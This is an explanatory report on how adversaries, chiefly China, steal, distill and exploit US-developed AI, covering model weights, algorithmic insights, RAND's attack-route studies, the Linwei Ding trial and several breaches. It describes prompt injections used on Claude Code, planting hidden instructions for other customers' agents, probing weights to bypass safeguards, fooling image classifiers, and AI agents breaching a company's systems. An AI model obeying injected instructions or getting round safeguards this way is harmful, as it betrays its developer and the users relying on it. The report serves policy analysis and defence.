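# Theft and Exploitation of US-Developed AI by Adversaries

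## What there is to steal, and who wants it

The theft and exploitation of US-developed AI is a national-security concern. Hostile states, which officials in Washington call adversaries, may obtain the technology and use it for their own ends or against the United States. Most of it belongs to private companies, above all OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and much of it exists as files, documents and know-how that a thief can copy while the owner keeps the original. Most of the worry is about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the best capability of their time.

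### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is built from compute, data and algorithms. Compute is processing power, which comes from thousands of specialized chips working together in data centers. The data is mostly text and runs to trillions of words. Algorithms are the methods that turn compute and data into a working model.

A new model begins as a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, with random values. During training, software feeds the model a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After enough repetitions, the weights encode grammar, facts, programming and a good deal of reasoning. Post-training then turns this text predictor into a usable assistant. One well-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has people compare the model's answers and then trains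 the model toward the ones they preferred.

Better algorithms greatly reduce the compute a developer needs. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the think tank RAND, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. On that trend, a developer two years behind on methods would need roughly eight times the compute to get the same result. A country that cannot buy enough advanced chips therefore has a strong reason to want other people's methods.

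### What a thief can take

The weights are the most obvious target, because they are the finished product. They are stored in a file on the developer's servers and in the data centers that run the model for customers. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) puts the file at several terabytes for the leading models, which makes smuggling it out difficult but possible. Toner is interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. Anyone with the file and enough chips to run it gets the model's abilities without the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that training took. They can also modify the model and build on it, but the file does not give them the developer's later models.

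Algorithmic insights are unpublished techniques that make models better or cheaper. An insight may be a new model design, a training recipe (the sequence of steps and settings), a way of cleaning data, or a trick for running a finished model faster. Some fill tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit in a sentence. Toner observes that researchers often carry them from one employer to the next in their heads. They are also hard to guard because they sit in source code, design documents, chat channels and slide decks, often in several of these at once. Participants in RAND's expert workshop thought that an idea as valuable as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

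A stolen insight is useful only to a thief with the compute, data and capable engineers to build with it. For such a thief, it can be worth more than any one set of weights because it applies to every model the thief trains afterward. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of RLHF. A rival who had obtained the technique before its publication would not have gained a model to deploy, but could have made each generation of its own language models far more usable. That advantage lasts only until others find the same idea or a better one replaces it, which can take weeks or years. Outsiders can also work out some techniques without stealing them, by watching how a product behaves, and a set of weights reveals part of the method that produced it.

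Most training data is text scraped from the internet, which a well-funded rival can scrape too. The scarcer data consists of commissioned examples written by people, human and machine rankings of alternative answers, and text generated by other models. Outside suppliers such as Mercor, which hackers breached in 2026, hold some of this material. A thief can train a model directly on stolen data and avoid the expense of collecting it. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, yields similar data through ordinary customer access.

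Nvidia, Google and other companies that design AI processors keep their chip designs as engineering files and specifications, which show how to build the hardware that supplies compute. These designs would be the hardest asset for a thief to use because, as Toner notes, a design has limited value without access to a leading-edge factory, and the Taiwanese company TSMC runs the overwhelming majority of those.

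The last item on the list is AI already deployed in the field. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2020), a briefing for members of Congress, the military buys the algorithm separately and builds it into a larger system, where its presence may not be obvious. A drone that has to recognize objects without a radio link must carry its model in its own memory. An enemy who recovers the wreck may also recover the weights, unless encryption or damage prevents it. If the model runs on a distant server, the wreck contains only the means of communicating with it. Onboard models are small and specialized compared with frontier models, so copying one adds less to a state's general abilities. Its main value to the captor is that engineers can study how the equipment interprets its surroundings and look for ways to fool it.

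### Using American AI without stealing it

Much US AI is available to anyone who asks or pays. Most businesses use commercial models through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers. The customer receives the model's answers but not its weights. The developer can monitor the traffic, refuse a request or close the account. However, Toner warns that tighter screening also blocks legitimate customers, which gives companies a commercial reason not to screen too strictly.

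Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, as Meta has done with Llama. Users can then run these open-weight models on their own hardware, alter them and remove the restrictions trained into them, all without the developer's knowledge, and the developer cannot recall the weights once it has published them. Much of the underlying research is also public. Google's researchers published the transformer architecture in 2017, and the Congressional Research Service noted in 2020 that civilian AI tools with possible uses in weapons were already widely available on unclassified websites to major powers and non-state groups.

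All this lowers the value of theft without removing it. A thief gains the difference in value between the stolen item and the best openly available alternative. That difference may be close to nothing for an ordinary model from two years ago, but it may be very large for the weights of an unreleased frontier model or for a training method that only one company knows.

### Secrecy and integrity

Security specialists distinguish breaches of confidentiality, which expose secret information, from breaches of integrity, which alter information. Copying a weights file breaches confidentiality, and the owner may not notice for a long time because the original stays in place. Slipping false examples into a training set breaches integrity, and the resulting model is no longer the one its developer meant to build. The two attacks need different kinds of access, since an intruder who can read a file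 cannot necessarily change it.

Theft is a breach of confidentiality, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately cover only that. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own, also covers integrity. On its page for the *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the agency describes its task as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing." Revealing the wrong thing is roughly a confidentiality problem, while a system that learns the wrong thing from tampered data has lost its integrity. The agency also includes availability, meaning that the system works when its users need it.

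### Whom Washington means by "adversaries"

"Adversaries" is an American policy label that in practice means China first, then Russia, Iran and North Korea, together with the companies, hackers and agents who act for them. Being Chinese does not by itself make a company an agent of the Chinese state.

China headed the list well before the current models. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body that Congress created, published its report in 2021. One chapter, *Technology Protection*, named China as the most significant source of technology theft and transfer. It described Russia as aggressive and capable but working on a smaller scale, with a focus on technology for defense. The chapter put the cost of Chinese technology theft at $300 billion to $600 billion a year, but that figure covers all technology, not just AI, and counts commercial deals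 and the evasion of export controls as well as espionage. Its cited source is a newspaper article quoting a US counterintelligence chief.

A better reason for the focus on China is its ability to use what it steals. Stolen insights and data are most useful to a country with AI companies, engineers and data centers, and China has all of these on a scale that Russia, Iran and North Korea do not. In RAND's account, the Chinese company DeepSeek matched leading US models on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the compute, thanks at least in part to algorithmic innovations. A weaker state could still run a stolen model if it had the chips, or sell a stolen secret to somebody better equipped. The public accusations also focus on China. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation of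 American models by China, as Kelley reported in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

China's ability to use stolen technology is also evidence that China doesn't need all of it. Toner, who considers the evidence of Chinese distillation strong, told the senators that Chinese AI scientists are innovative and that it would be a mistake to base policy on assuming they aren't. Talent also flows from China to the United States. NSCAI reported that 85 to 90 percent of the top Chinese doctoral students who come to US universities stay in the country after graduating, and it advised against cutting most research ties.

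### How the official concern grew

An early version of the argument compared software with aircraft. The Congressional Research Service, drawing on a 2017 study by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan for Harvard's Belfer Center, observed that China might steal the plans for an F-35 and still need years to find the materials and develop the manufacturing processes, whereas stolen code can be used immediately and copied at will.

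The comparison now fits some targets better than others. It was made with narrow systems in mind, such as image recognizers, which run on modest hardware. Frontier weights still fit it fairly well, though a thief needs a stock of advanced chips to run them for many users. Algorithmic insights fit it less well, because using them takes a research team and a training run. Chip designs are more like the F-35 plans, nearly useless to a thief without the factory.

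By 2021 the concern had spread from code to the whole system that produces it. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, closer scrutiny of foreign investors, and better protection for university research. It also warned that overprotection could stifle innovation and harm American competitiveness, which has remained a concern since.

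Two years later, on September 28, 2023, NSA director General Paul Nakasone announced an AI Security Center that would bring together the agency's scattered work on securing AI and develop best practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks. Clark (2023), in *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*, quotes Nakasone as saying that adversaries with a long record of "theft and exploitation of our intellectual property" would now try to "co-opt our advances in AI and corrupt our application of it." Nakasone was concerned about both confidentiality and integrity, but he gave no example of either being breached in AI.

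The NSA's center is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, presumably because of an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence." The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the order on September 29, though *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found some agencies still using the old term. The center still finds vulnerabilities, works with industry and issues guidance, with the stated mission of promoting the secure development, integration and adoption of AI in national security systems and among defense contractors. Its guidance also covers threats other than foreign spies. A document that NSA (2026) announced in October, written with CISA and other bodies, deals with AI agents that act outside their users' intentions during testing.

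Where the center will end up is uncertain. It is part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026), citing anonymous sources, reports that the agency is reorganizing around five missions, including one for China and one for AI, and had not decided what would happen to the Collaboration Center.

On December 8, 2026 the NSA said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" the AI companies' "models, research, and people." Lotz (2026), in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, wrote that a recent scandal involving Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, and a suspected Chinese spy had underscored the threat from abroad. The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), a Reuters dispatch, connects the statement to reports that the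 NSA was considering security clearances for people doing sensitive AI-driven cryptography and a right to see significant code-breaking results first. In its own defense, the NSA denied that it was slowing technology down. According to Lotz, the dispute arose from a fear that China could steal the companies' cryptographic work to advance its own code-breaking. A model's discoveries would then be worth stealing too, since a thief could use them without having the model.

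## The difference between self-use and exploitation

A state that stole an American company's code-breaking research could use it to find and replace weak ciphers in its own government's systems, which would be self-use. It could also use the research to read American messages, which would be exploitation. The theft and the stolen files would be the same in both cases, and only the target would differ.

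### The definitions

Acquisition means obtaining the technology, or the use of it, by any route, including hacking a developer's servers and downloading a file the developer has published. The term is neutral because people disagree about which routes are wrongful, and most of all about distillation. The law firm Beck Reed Riden notes in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* that American trade-secret law treats reverse engineering of a publicly available product as a proper way to learn how it works. The firm considers it a harder question whether harvesting a model's answers through a public API is reverse engineering or theft.

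Self-use means using the acquired technology for the taker's own ends, without directing it at the developer or the developer's country. Examples include a ministry that translates documents with a stolen model and a police force that uses one to track dissidents at home. Self-use can do great harm, though not to the country the technology came from.

Exploitation is the use of acquired technology against its developer or the developer's country. The taker can use the technology's capability directly, for instance by having a stolen model search American software for flaws. Or the taker can use knowledge of the technology to defeat the original system, which Americans still rely on (make it fail or get past it), or to corrupt it (change it so that it no longer works as its developer intended).

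The Congressional Research Service describes an experiment in which researchers had access to the algorithm and training data of a semiautonomous vehicle's image classifier. With a few carefully placed pieces of tape, they got it to identify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. This gave them a way to defeat that classifier, but not a better one of their own. Having the technology helps with such attacks but isn't always necessary. A team at MIT later got a classifier to label a picture of machine guns as a helicopter without seeing its data or algorithm. *Evaluating the Resiliency of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Bastian, 2022), a briefing from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, calls methods that "degrade, deny, deceive, and/or manipulate AI systems" "adversarial AI."

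Self-use and exploitation also remain useful for different lengths of time. A state can use a stolen model for as long as it is good enough for the job, even if its developer has retired the original. Knowledge of how to fool a system loses its value once the United States replaces that system with one that has different weaknesses. But a state may still benefit from studying a model that is too weak to be worth running if the US military depends on it.

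### What officials mean by "exploitation"

American officials use the word "exploitation" in several senses. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed a White House memo about Chinese distillation. *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Kratsios accused foreign entities of "exploiting American expertise and innovation." Another passage, in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), refers to models "derived from acts of malicious exploitation." In both passages, the copying itself is the exploitation, whatever anyone later does with the copy.

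This use of "exploitation" matches ordinary English, in which exploiting people's work means profiting from it without paying them, but it also makes the word a serious accusation. China's Foreign Ministry called the American claims groundless and a smear on the achievements of the country's AI industry. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai read the campaign against distillation as a sign of American unease over China's advances, especially its open-source models.

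The Congressional Research Service used "exploitation" more broadly in 2020. Under that heading, it grouped hacking machines that run AI, such as vehicles, with stealing AI software and deceiving image classifiers. In each case an enemy takes advantage of a weakness, which is roughly what security engineers mean by an exploit. In this sense, stealing software counts as exploitation whether the thief uses it in a factory or in a missile aimed at an American ship.

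General Nakasone used forms of "exploit" in two senses in a 2023 speech. He spoke of the "theft and exploitation" of American intellectual property. He also predicted, in a sentence quoted in Washington Technology's *NSA to stand up AI security center*, that adversaries would "explore and exploit vulnerabilities in US and allied AI systems." His verbs "co-opt" and "corrupt" are more useful because they distinguish taking over American advances from damaging the American application of AI.

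Nakasone's verbs come close to the distinction between self-use and exploitation, but they classify cases by what happens to the American technology. "Co-opt" therefore covers both self-use and use against the United States. An adversary that has co-opted a model may use it to run a hospital or to attack an American power grid.

Congress and the White House often describe AI security in terms of what can happen to a model. The defense authorization bill for fiscal 2026, as summarized in Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), told the NSA's director to look for vulnerabilities in advanced AI, with a focus on "theft or sabotage." Government Executive (2026) describes a presidential memo from June as an effort to keep models from being "stolen, copied or compromised." Both leave out the use of a capability against others, because it doesn't change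 the American original. Representative Darin LaHood gave a better warning, quoted in Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill offered by LaHood, Moolenaar seeks to secure, protect American AI*, that adversaries must not "steal, exploit, or weaponize American innovation." His "weaponize" seems to mean what "exploitation" means here.

From here on, exploitation means only use against the developer or the developer's country. The main reason for this narrower definition is that copying a model doesn't prove hostile use. If copying counted as exploitation, proof that a Chinese company had copied a model would also count as proof of hostile use, and nobody would have to find out what the company did with the copy. The narrower definition also covers hostile uses of technology that the user obtained lawfully, which a word for theft would not. However, it differs from the White House's usage, so "exploitation"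 in a government document may mean no more than copying.

### How the technology was obtained and how it is used

An adversary can put the technology to any kind of use, however it obtained it. In the table below, "captured" means recovered from equipment in the field, and "rented" means used through an account on the developer's servers, whether or not the customer was honest about its identity. Most of the examples are hypothetical. Two of the self-use examples come from the September advisory on Chinese distillation by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). According to the agencies, the Chinese company Alibaba distilled Claude models and GPT-5 to improve, among other things, its own models' customer service dialogue, and another Chinese company, MiniMax, used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code for internal software development.

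| How obtained | Self-use | Exploitation: wielding the capability | Exploitation: defeating or corrupting the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen | A state runs the model in its hospitals | Its hackers have the model search American software for flaws | Its engineers study the weights to find requests that get past the developer's safeguards |
| Captured | An army puts a drone's recognition model into its own border patrol drones | It uses the model to pick out American vehicles as targets | It tests camouflage on the model until the model no longer recognizes a tank |
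| Distilled | Alibaba improves its models' customer service dialogue | An intelligence service uses the imitation to write propaganda for American voters | Attackers rehearse on the imitation, then try the same tricks on the original |
| Lawfully downloaded | A university adapts the model to a local language | An army plans a strike on an American base with it | Attackers look for weaknesses that American products built on the same weights share |
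| Rented | MiniMax has Claude Code write and analyze its software | A spy agency has the model help it break into an American network | Attackers learn which hidden instructions the model obeys, then plant them where other customers' AI agents will read them |

American legislation tends to cover one row or one column of this table. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in April, covers the distilled row. It defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The querying must also get around access controls, rely on false credentials or break terms that forbid such training. The definition applies whatever the new model is for, so it would cover a company that distilled Claude to make a better hospital assistant.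 It would not cover a spy who used a false account to write malware, because the spy trains no model.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that otherwise supports the bill, objects that the definition is too broad because it relies heavily on violations of terms of service. Companies write those terms, so a company could expand what counts as an offense by changing them.

U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504*, which is already in force, comes closer to covering the right-hand column. This part of the yearly defense act required the NSA to have an AI security center. It defines "counter-artificial intelligence" as techniques for extracting information about an AI system, or for learning to manipulate one, in order to subvert the confidentiality, integrity or availability of that system or an adjacent one. Testing camouflage on a captured model fits this definition well, since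 the army learns to manipulate the system to make it fail. The definition is wider than the second form of exploitation in one respect, because it includes confidentiality and so also covers probing a model merely to steal its secrets. It leaves out most of the middle column, such as using a stolen model to attack an ordinary payroll system, which does not subvert any AI.

### Hard cases

A state that steals a frontier model and runs it in its hospitals is engaged in self-use. The theft was a hostile act against the developer, but it belongs to acquisition, and treating patients harms no American. It makes more sense to classify a use only by what the model itself is doing, and not by indirect gains such as money saved on medicine that can pay for missiles. If those gains counted, every use that made the state richer would be exploitation and the distinction would be meaningless.

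If the state instead sells the model worldwide at a fraction of the developer's price, the answer depends on what "against" means. The sale hurts the developer. PYMNTS's *Chinese AI Firms Could Face Penalties for Copying US Models*, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic worry that copies could draw away customers and undercut them on price. But if any damage to the developer were enough, nearly all commercial use of a copy would count as exploitation, as it does in the White House's usage. The better test is whether the seller is trying to damage the developer or make money.

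That test is harder to apply, because a low price is weak evidence of hostile purpose. A seller that did not pay for the training can charge less and still make a profit. Years of sales below running cost, with state money covering the losses, would be stronger evidence, although young technology companies also sell at a loss to win customers. Huizenga called model extraction a form of "Chinese economic coercion," but that label assumes the hostile purpose that needs to be shown. In a case running the other way, O'Brien reports that Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, based its latest product on an open model from China's Moonshot AI. Few Americans would call that an attack on Moonshot, however cheaply Anysphere sold the product. The cheap sale of a stolen model, though it still involves theft, is therefore self-use unless there is evidence of a plan to ruin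 the developer.

An army's use of a model for logistics, one of the military fields that the Congressional Research Service lists for AI, is also self-use in most circumstances. A model that predicts when army trucks will need new parts does the same job it would do for a delivery company. But if that army goes to war with the United States and uses the same model, unchanged, to schedule ammunition for the front, it is using the model against the country it came from. Use in the period before a war is harder to classify. A workable threshold is when the army applies the model to a particular operation against American forces, including planning. People who believe that China's whole military buildup is aimed at the United States will want an earlier threshold.

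Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues for sanctions on Chinese AI companies. It contends that abilities distilled from American models reach Chinese military and intelligence systems through "military-civil fusion," Beijing's strategy of joining civilian and military development. If so, one company's self-use enables exploitation by someone else. The mechanism is plausible, but the article names no military system that runs on distilled abilities. It also concedes that the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any particular Chinese company's development. The company's use and the military's use are better judged separately, even when the same abilities pass from one to the other.

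An army that downloads an open-weight model has not stolen it, since the developer offered the file to everyone. As with a stolen model, the army's use can still be either self-use, such as predicting truck repairs, or exploitation, such as planning a strike on an American base. The Huizenga bill does not cover this case because it protects only models whose owners keep the weights private.

If a spy agency opens a paid account under a false name and uses a US-developed model to help it break into a US government department's network, that is a clear case of exploitation. The agency never possesses the model, but it is using an American capability against the United States. If the same agency used the model to break into a Brazilian ministry and read Brazilian documents, that would be self-use, despite the harm to Brazil. If it broke into the ministry to read what the US government had sent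 there, that would be exploitation, because the United States would again be the target.

The NSA, CISA and FBI say MiniMax used prompt injections, which are inputs written to override a model's instructions, to try to get Claude Code to identify as a MiniMax product. This is manipulation of the original model, and on a strict reading it might count as an attempt to defeat it. But the injections could affect only MiniMax's own sessions, and the company was using the tool to write its own software. They fit better under acquisition, as a way to make a rented product serve the renter's purposes. Injections that switched off the safeguards for anyone who copied them, or that worked on other customers' sessions, would be exploitation.

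### One model for every use

These cases are hard largely because a frontier model is a general-purpose tool. Dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications, is much older than AI, but adapting it from one application to the other usually took some work. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of image recognition, which developers can train to find cats in YouTube videos or terrorist activity in drone footage. Switching from the first use to the second requires collecting the footage and retraining the system. A frontier model needs no retraining to serve both a nurse and a hacker, who can use the same weights on the same machines at the same time.

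The same request can sometimes serve both self-use and exploitation. Suppose a state asks a stolen model to look for security flaws in an operating system that both its own government and American agencies use. The state can use the resulting list to repair its own machines, which is self-use, but the list also shows where American machines are open to attack. Exploitation begins only when someone uses the list against an American network, which may happen years later or never.

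"Self-use" and "exploitation" therefore describe particular uses, and the same owner can put the same model to both on the same day. A thief need not have chosen between them at the time of the theft. Investigators may learn from the developer's logs that someone copied the weights or harvested millions of answers. But they can learn from those logs what the technology is used for only when the user is renting it, because then every request passes through the developer's servers. Once a state runs a copy in its own data centers, the United States would have to spy on those data centers to learn how the copy is used.

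## How models, secrets and data are stolen

An outsider who wants a file from an AI company's servers usually has to get past several defenses. The intrusion might start with an email that tricks an employee into typing a password into a fake login page. The intruder then signs in as that employee, gains an administrator's wider permissions, and searches for a machine that holds the file or a copy of it. The last step is exfiltration, moving the data out of the company's systems. An employee who already has permission to open the file only has to complete that last step.

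### The main routes

Network intrusion often relies on flaws in software. Attackers can use flaws that the software's maker has already fixed, because many organizations are slow to install the fix. They can also use a zero-day, a flaw the maker doesn't know about yet, but this is more expensive. An intruder with stolen credentials, such as passwords or access keys, may not need a software flaw. Employees sometimes leave working keys in code they post online, where anyone can search for them.

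Attackers can get around a company's own defenses by going through its suppliers. AI developers depend on other firms' cloud services and office software, and they build their programs partly from open-source code. Someone who slips malicious code into a popular open-source package can reach every company that installs it. Other suppliers, such as contractors who prepare training data, hold a developer's secrets themselves.

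Attackers can gain physical access by stealing a laptop at a conference or planting a device in an office. RAND's 2024 study of how to protect model weights mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Computers also leak electromagnetic signals, and a well-equipped spy can sometimes recover data from them without touching the machine.

Intelligence services can also bribe or blackmail an employee, or get their own agent hired. In elicitation, a spy draws secrets out of someone through ordinary conversation, and the person may never realize it. Plenty of information also leaks without a spy, for example when a researcher says too much in a conference talk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a newer kind of accidental leak, in which a company's internal coding assistant shows one team's secret work to a colleague who isn't allowed to see it.

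Job moves are the hardest route to police because changing jobs is legal. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements not to join a competitor. A researcher who leaves may take general skills but not the former employer's documents. A training technique the researcher remembers can still be a trade secret, but the former employer would have to find out that the new one was using it and prove where it came from.

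### How RAND counted the routes

The 2024 study lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights. To compile the list, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They also searched published sources for attacks on digital systems of any kind. They included a method if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully. They included some methods without public evidence, either because most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely to work, or because several experts said it had been used in secret.

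The researchers then scored each route from 1 to 5 for five classes of attacker. The weakest class is roughly one person with limited professional expertise, a few days and $1,000. The strongest is roughly a thousand leading specialists with years to work, up to $1 billion and state backing. Each score is a rough estimate of how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. An attack counted as a success if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if it didn't reach them. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and the researchers settled on a "center of mass" of their opinions rather than an average.

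Eight of the 38 routes were scored as probably out of reach for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and about what weaker attackers can do. They disagreed much more about physical access, suppliers, human spying and the capabilities of leading states. Public evidence is scarcest in these areas, so the scores for the strongest attackers are the least certain.

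Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the method to algorithmic insights. Twenty experts in AI and security took part in their workshop in May 2025, ten in person in San Francisco and ten in their own time. Each expert answered yes or no on whether an attack was feasible and whether defenses could reduce it, and the researchers converted the totals to a five-point scale. They kept an attack route only if it led directly toward an insight, was feasible, required its own security measures, and was clearly distinct from the others. It also had to differ from the 2024 routes or need adapting to insights.

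They ended up with 44 routes in the same nine categories, most of them carried over from 2024. Six are new and specific to insights:

- risks from former employees
- elicitation
- surveillance from outside the building
- surveillance from inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets

The newer list drops distillation and adds seduction, among other changes. The rise from 38 routes to 44 is weak evidence that insights are harder to protect than weights, because both totals depend on how finely the researchers divided the routes. The new routes themselves are better evidence, since nearly all of them involve people talking or displaying something, and nobody can leak weights that way.

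### Why weak attackers can use human routes

The participants in the 2026 study rated human spying and other non-hacking risks, especially those from a company's own staff and procedures, as highly feasible for every class of attacker. Some computer-based routes also scored well for the weakest class, including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and tampering with open-source software. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the routes open to everyone work mainly because defenders make mistakes. For example, any attacker can use a password left on a public website, and anyone sitting next to a researcher who talks too freely on a train can overhear an idea.

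Tampering with hardware before it reaches the company requires physical access or connections at the manufacturer. The experts thought this was much harder for the two weakest classes of attacker. Placing an agent in a research team would be similarly hard for them, because it can take years and requires someone qualified for the job.

A high score doesn't mean that an amateur could obtain any secret they chose. The passenger on the train hears only what the researcher happens to discuss, and may not understand why it matters. An intelligence service can choose a technique, find the people who know it, and keep trying. The ratings are also expert judgments, not based on a count of real thefts. They do support the conclusion that a company cannot keep its insights from China just by making its network too difficult for Chinese hackers to break into.

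### Linwei Ding and the Economic Espionage Act

An insider carried out the best-documented theft of American AI technology. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account, according to the Department of Justice's January 2026 press release, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. According to the original indictment, he pasted text from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those.

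The files described the custom AI chips, graphics processor systems and networking cards that Google uses to train and run large models, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They contained no model weights. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and then founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying Google's technology with some changes. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

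Prosecutors charged him under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which creates two crimes. In both, the information must be a trade secret, meaning that the owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. For theft of trade secrets, under section 1832, prosecutors must prove that the defendant took the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner. For economic espionage, under section 1831, they must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or an organization or agent acting for one. The maximum sentence is 10 years for each count of theft and 15 for each count of espionage.

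Before the trial, Ding argued that the espionage charge could not apply because no government had sponsored the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this argument, ruling that section 1831 does not require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported. According to PYMNTS, the judge held that it was enough for Ding to have known or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors did not have to show that he had handed over a secret.

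Even that was hard to prove. At trial, prosecutors cited Ding's application to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China reach an international level of computing power. They also argued that he meant to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government. The defense replied that he had never used the documents for his startup or for China. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) quotes his lawyer as saying that for months Ding "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did." On January 29, 2026, the jury convicted him on all 14 counts, seven of each crime.

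In August, Chhabria threw out Ding's seven espionage convictions but let the seven theft convictions stand, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. He found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in it. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government," according to the ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

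The dates mattered because most of the copying came earlier. At a hearing before the ruling, Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to conclude that Ding already intended to benefit an arm of the Chinese state when he uploaded files in the spring of 2023 (Courthouse News, *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*). *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, by the lawyers Adams and Brown (2026), concludes that timing, and even a defendant's ineptitude, can undermine proof of intent to help a foreign government.

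On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that Ding must also serve two years of supervised release and pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage convictions, and Ding is appealing his conviction for theft, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

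In October, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and MiraclePlus, a startup program that had given Zhisuan seed money, along with three entities linked to MiraclePlus. It accused Zhisuan, rather than the Chinese state, of knowingly engaging in or benefiting from a significant theft of American trade secrets. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the sanctions egregious. The ministry said the country's progress in AI came from its own long-term research and investment and had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

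The case proves that Ding stole files to benefit a Chinese startup, but not that he stole them for the Chinese state. The acquittal doesn't prove that the state had no interest in the files, since prosecutors had to establish the link beyond a reasonable doubt. But officials who cite Ding as an example of Chinese espionage are relying on the part of the case that failed. His plan to build a supercomputer for a business in China would have been self-use, and no public evidence shows that he carried it out. Neither crime requires proof that anyone used the technology against the United States.

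### Other known breaches

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The New York Times revealed the intrusion more than a year later, in *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too* (Metz, 2024). OpenAI's executives had told employees and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they believed, without an FBI investigation, that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

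Mercor, which recruits specialists to write and grade training examples for several leading AI companies, was breached in 2026. It linked the attack to a compromise of LiteLLM, an open-source package that programmers use to send requests to different AI models. A break-in at a supplier like Mercor can expose material from more than one AI developer without any intrusion into the developers' own networks.

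In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations with its models. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards. If the agents did reach internal messages, the breach could have exposed unpublished techniques, which employees often discuss in internal chats, even though it exposed no weights.

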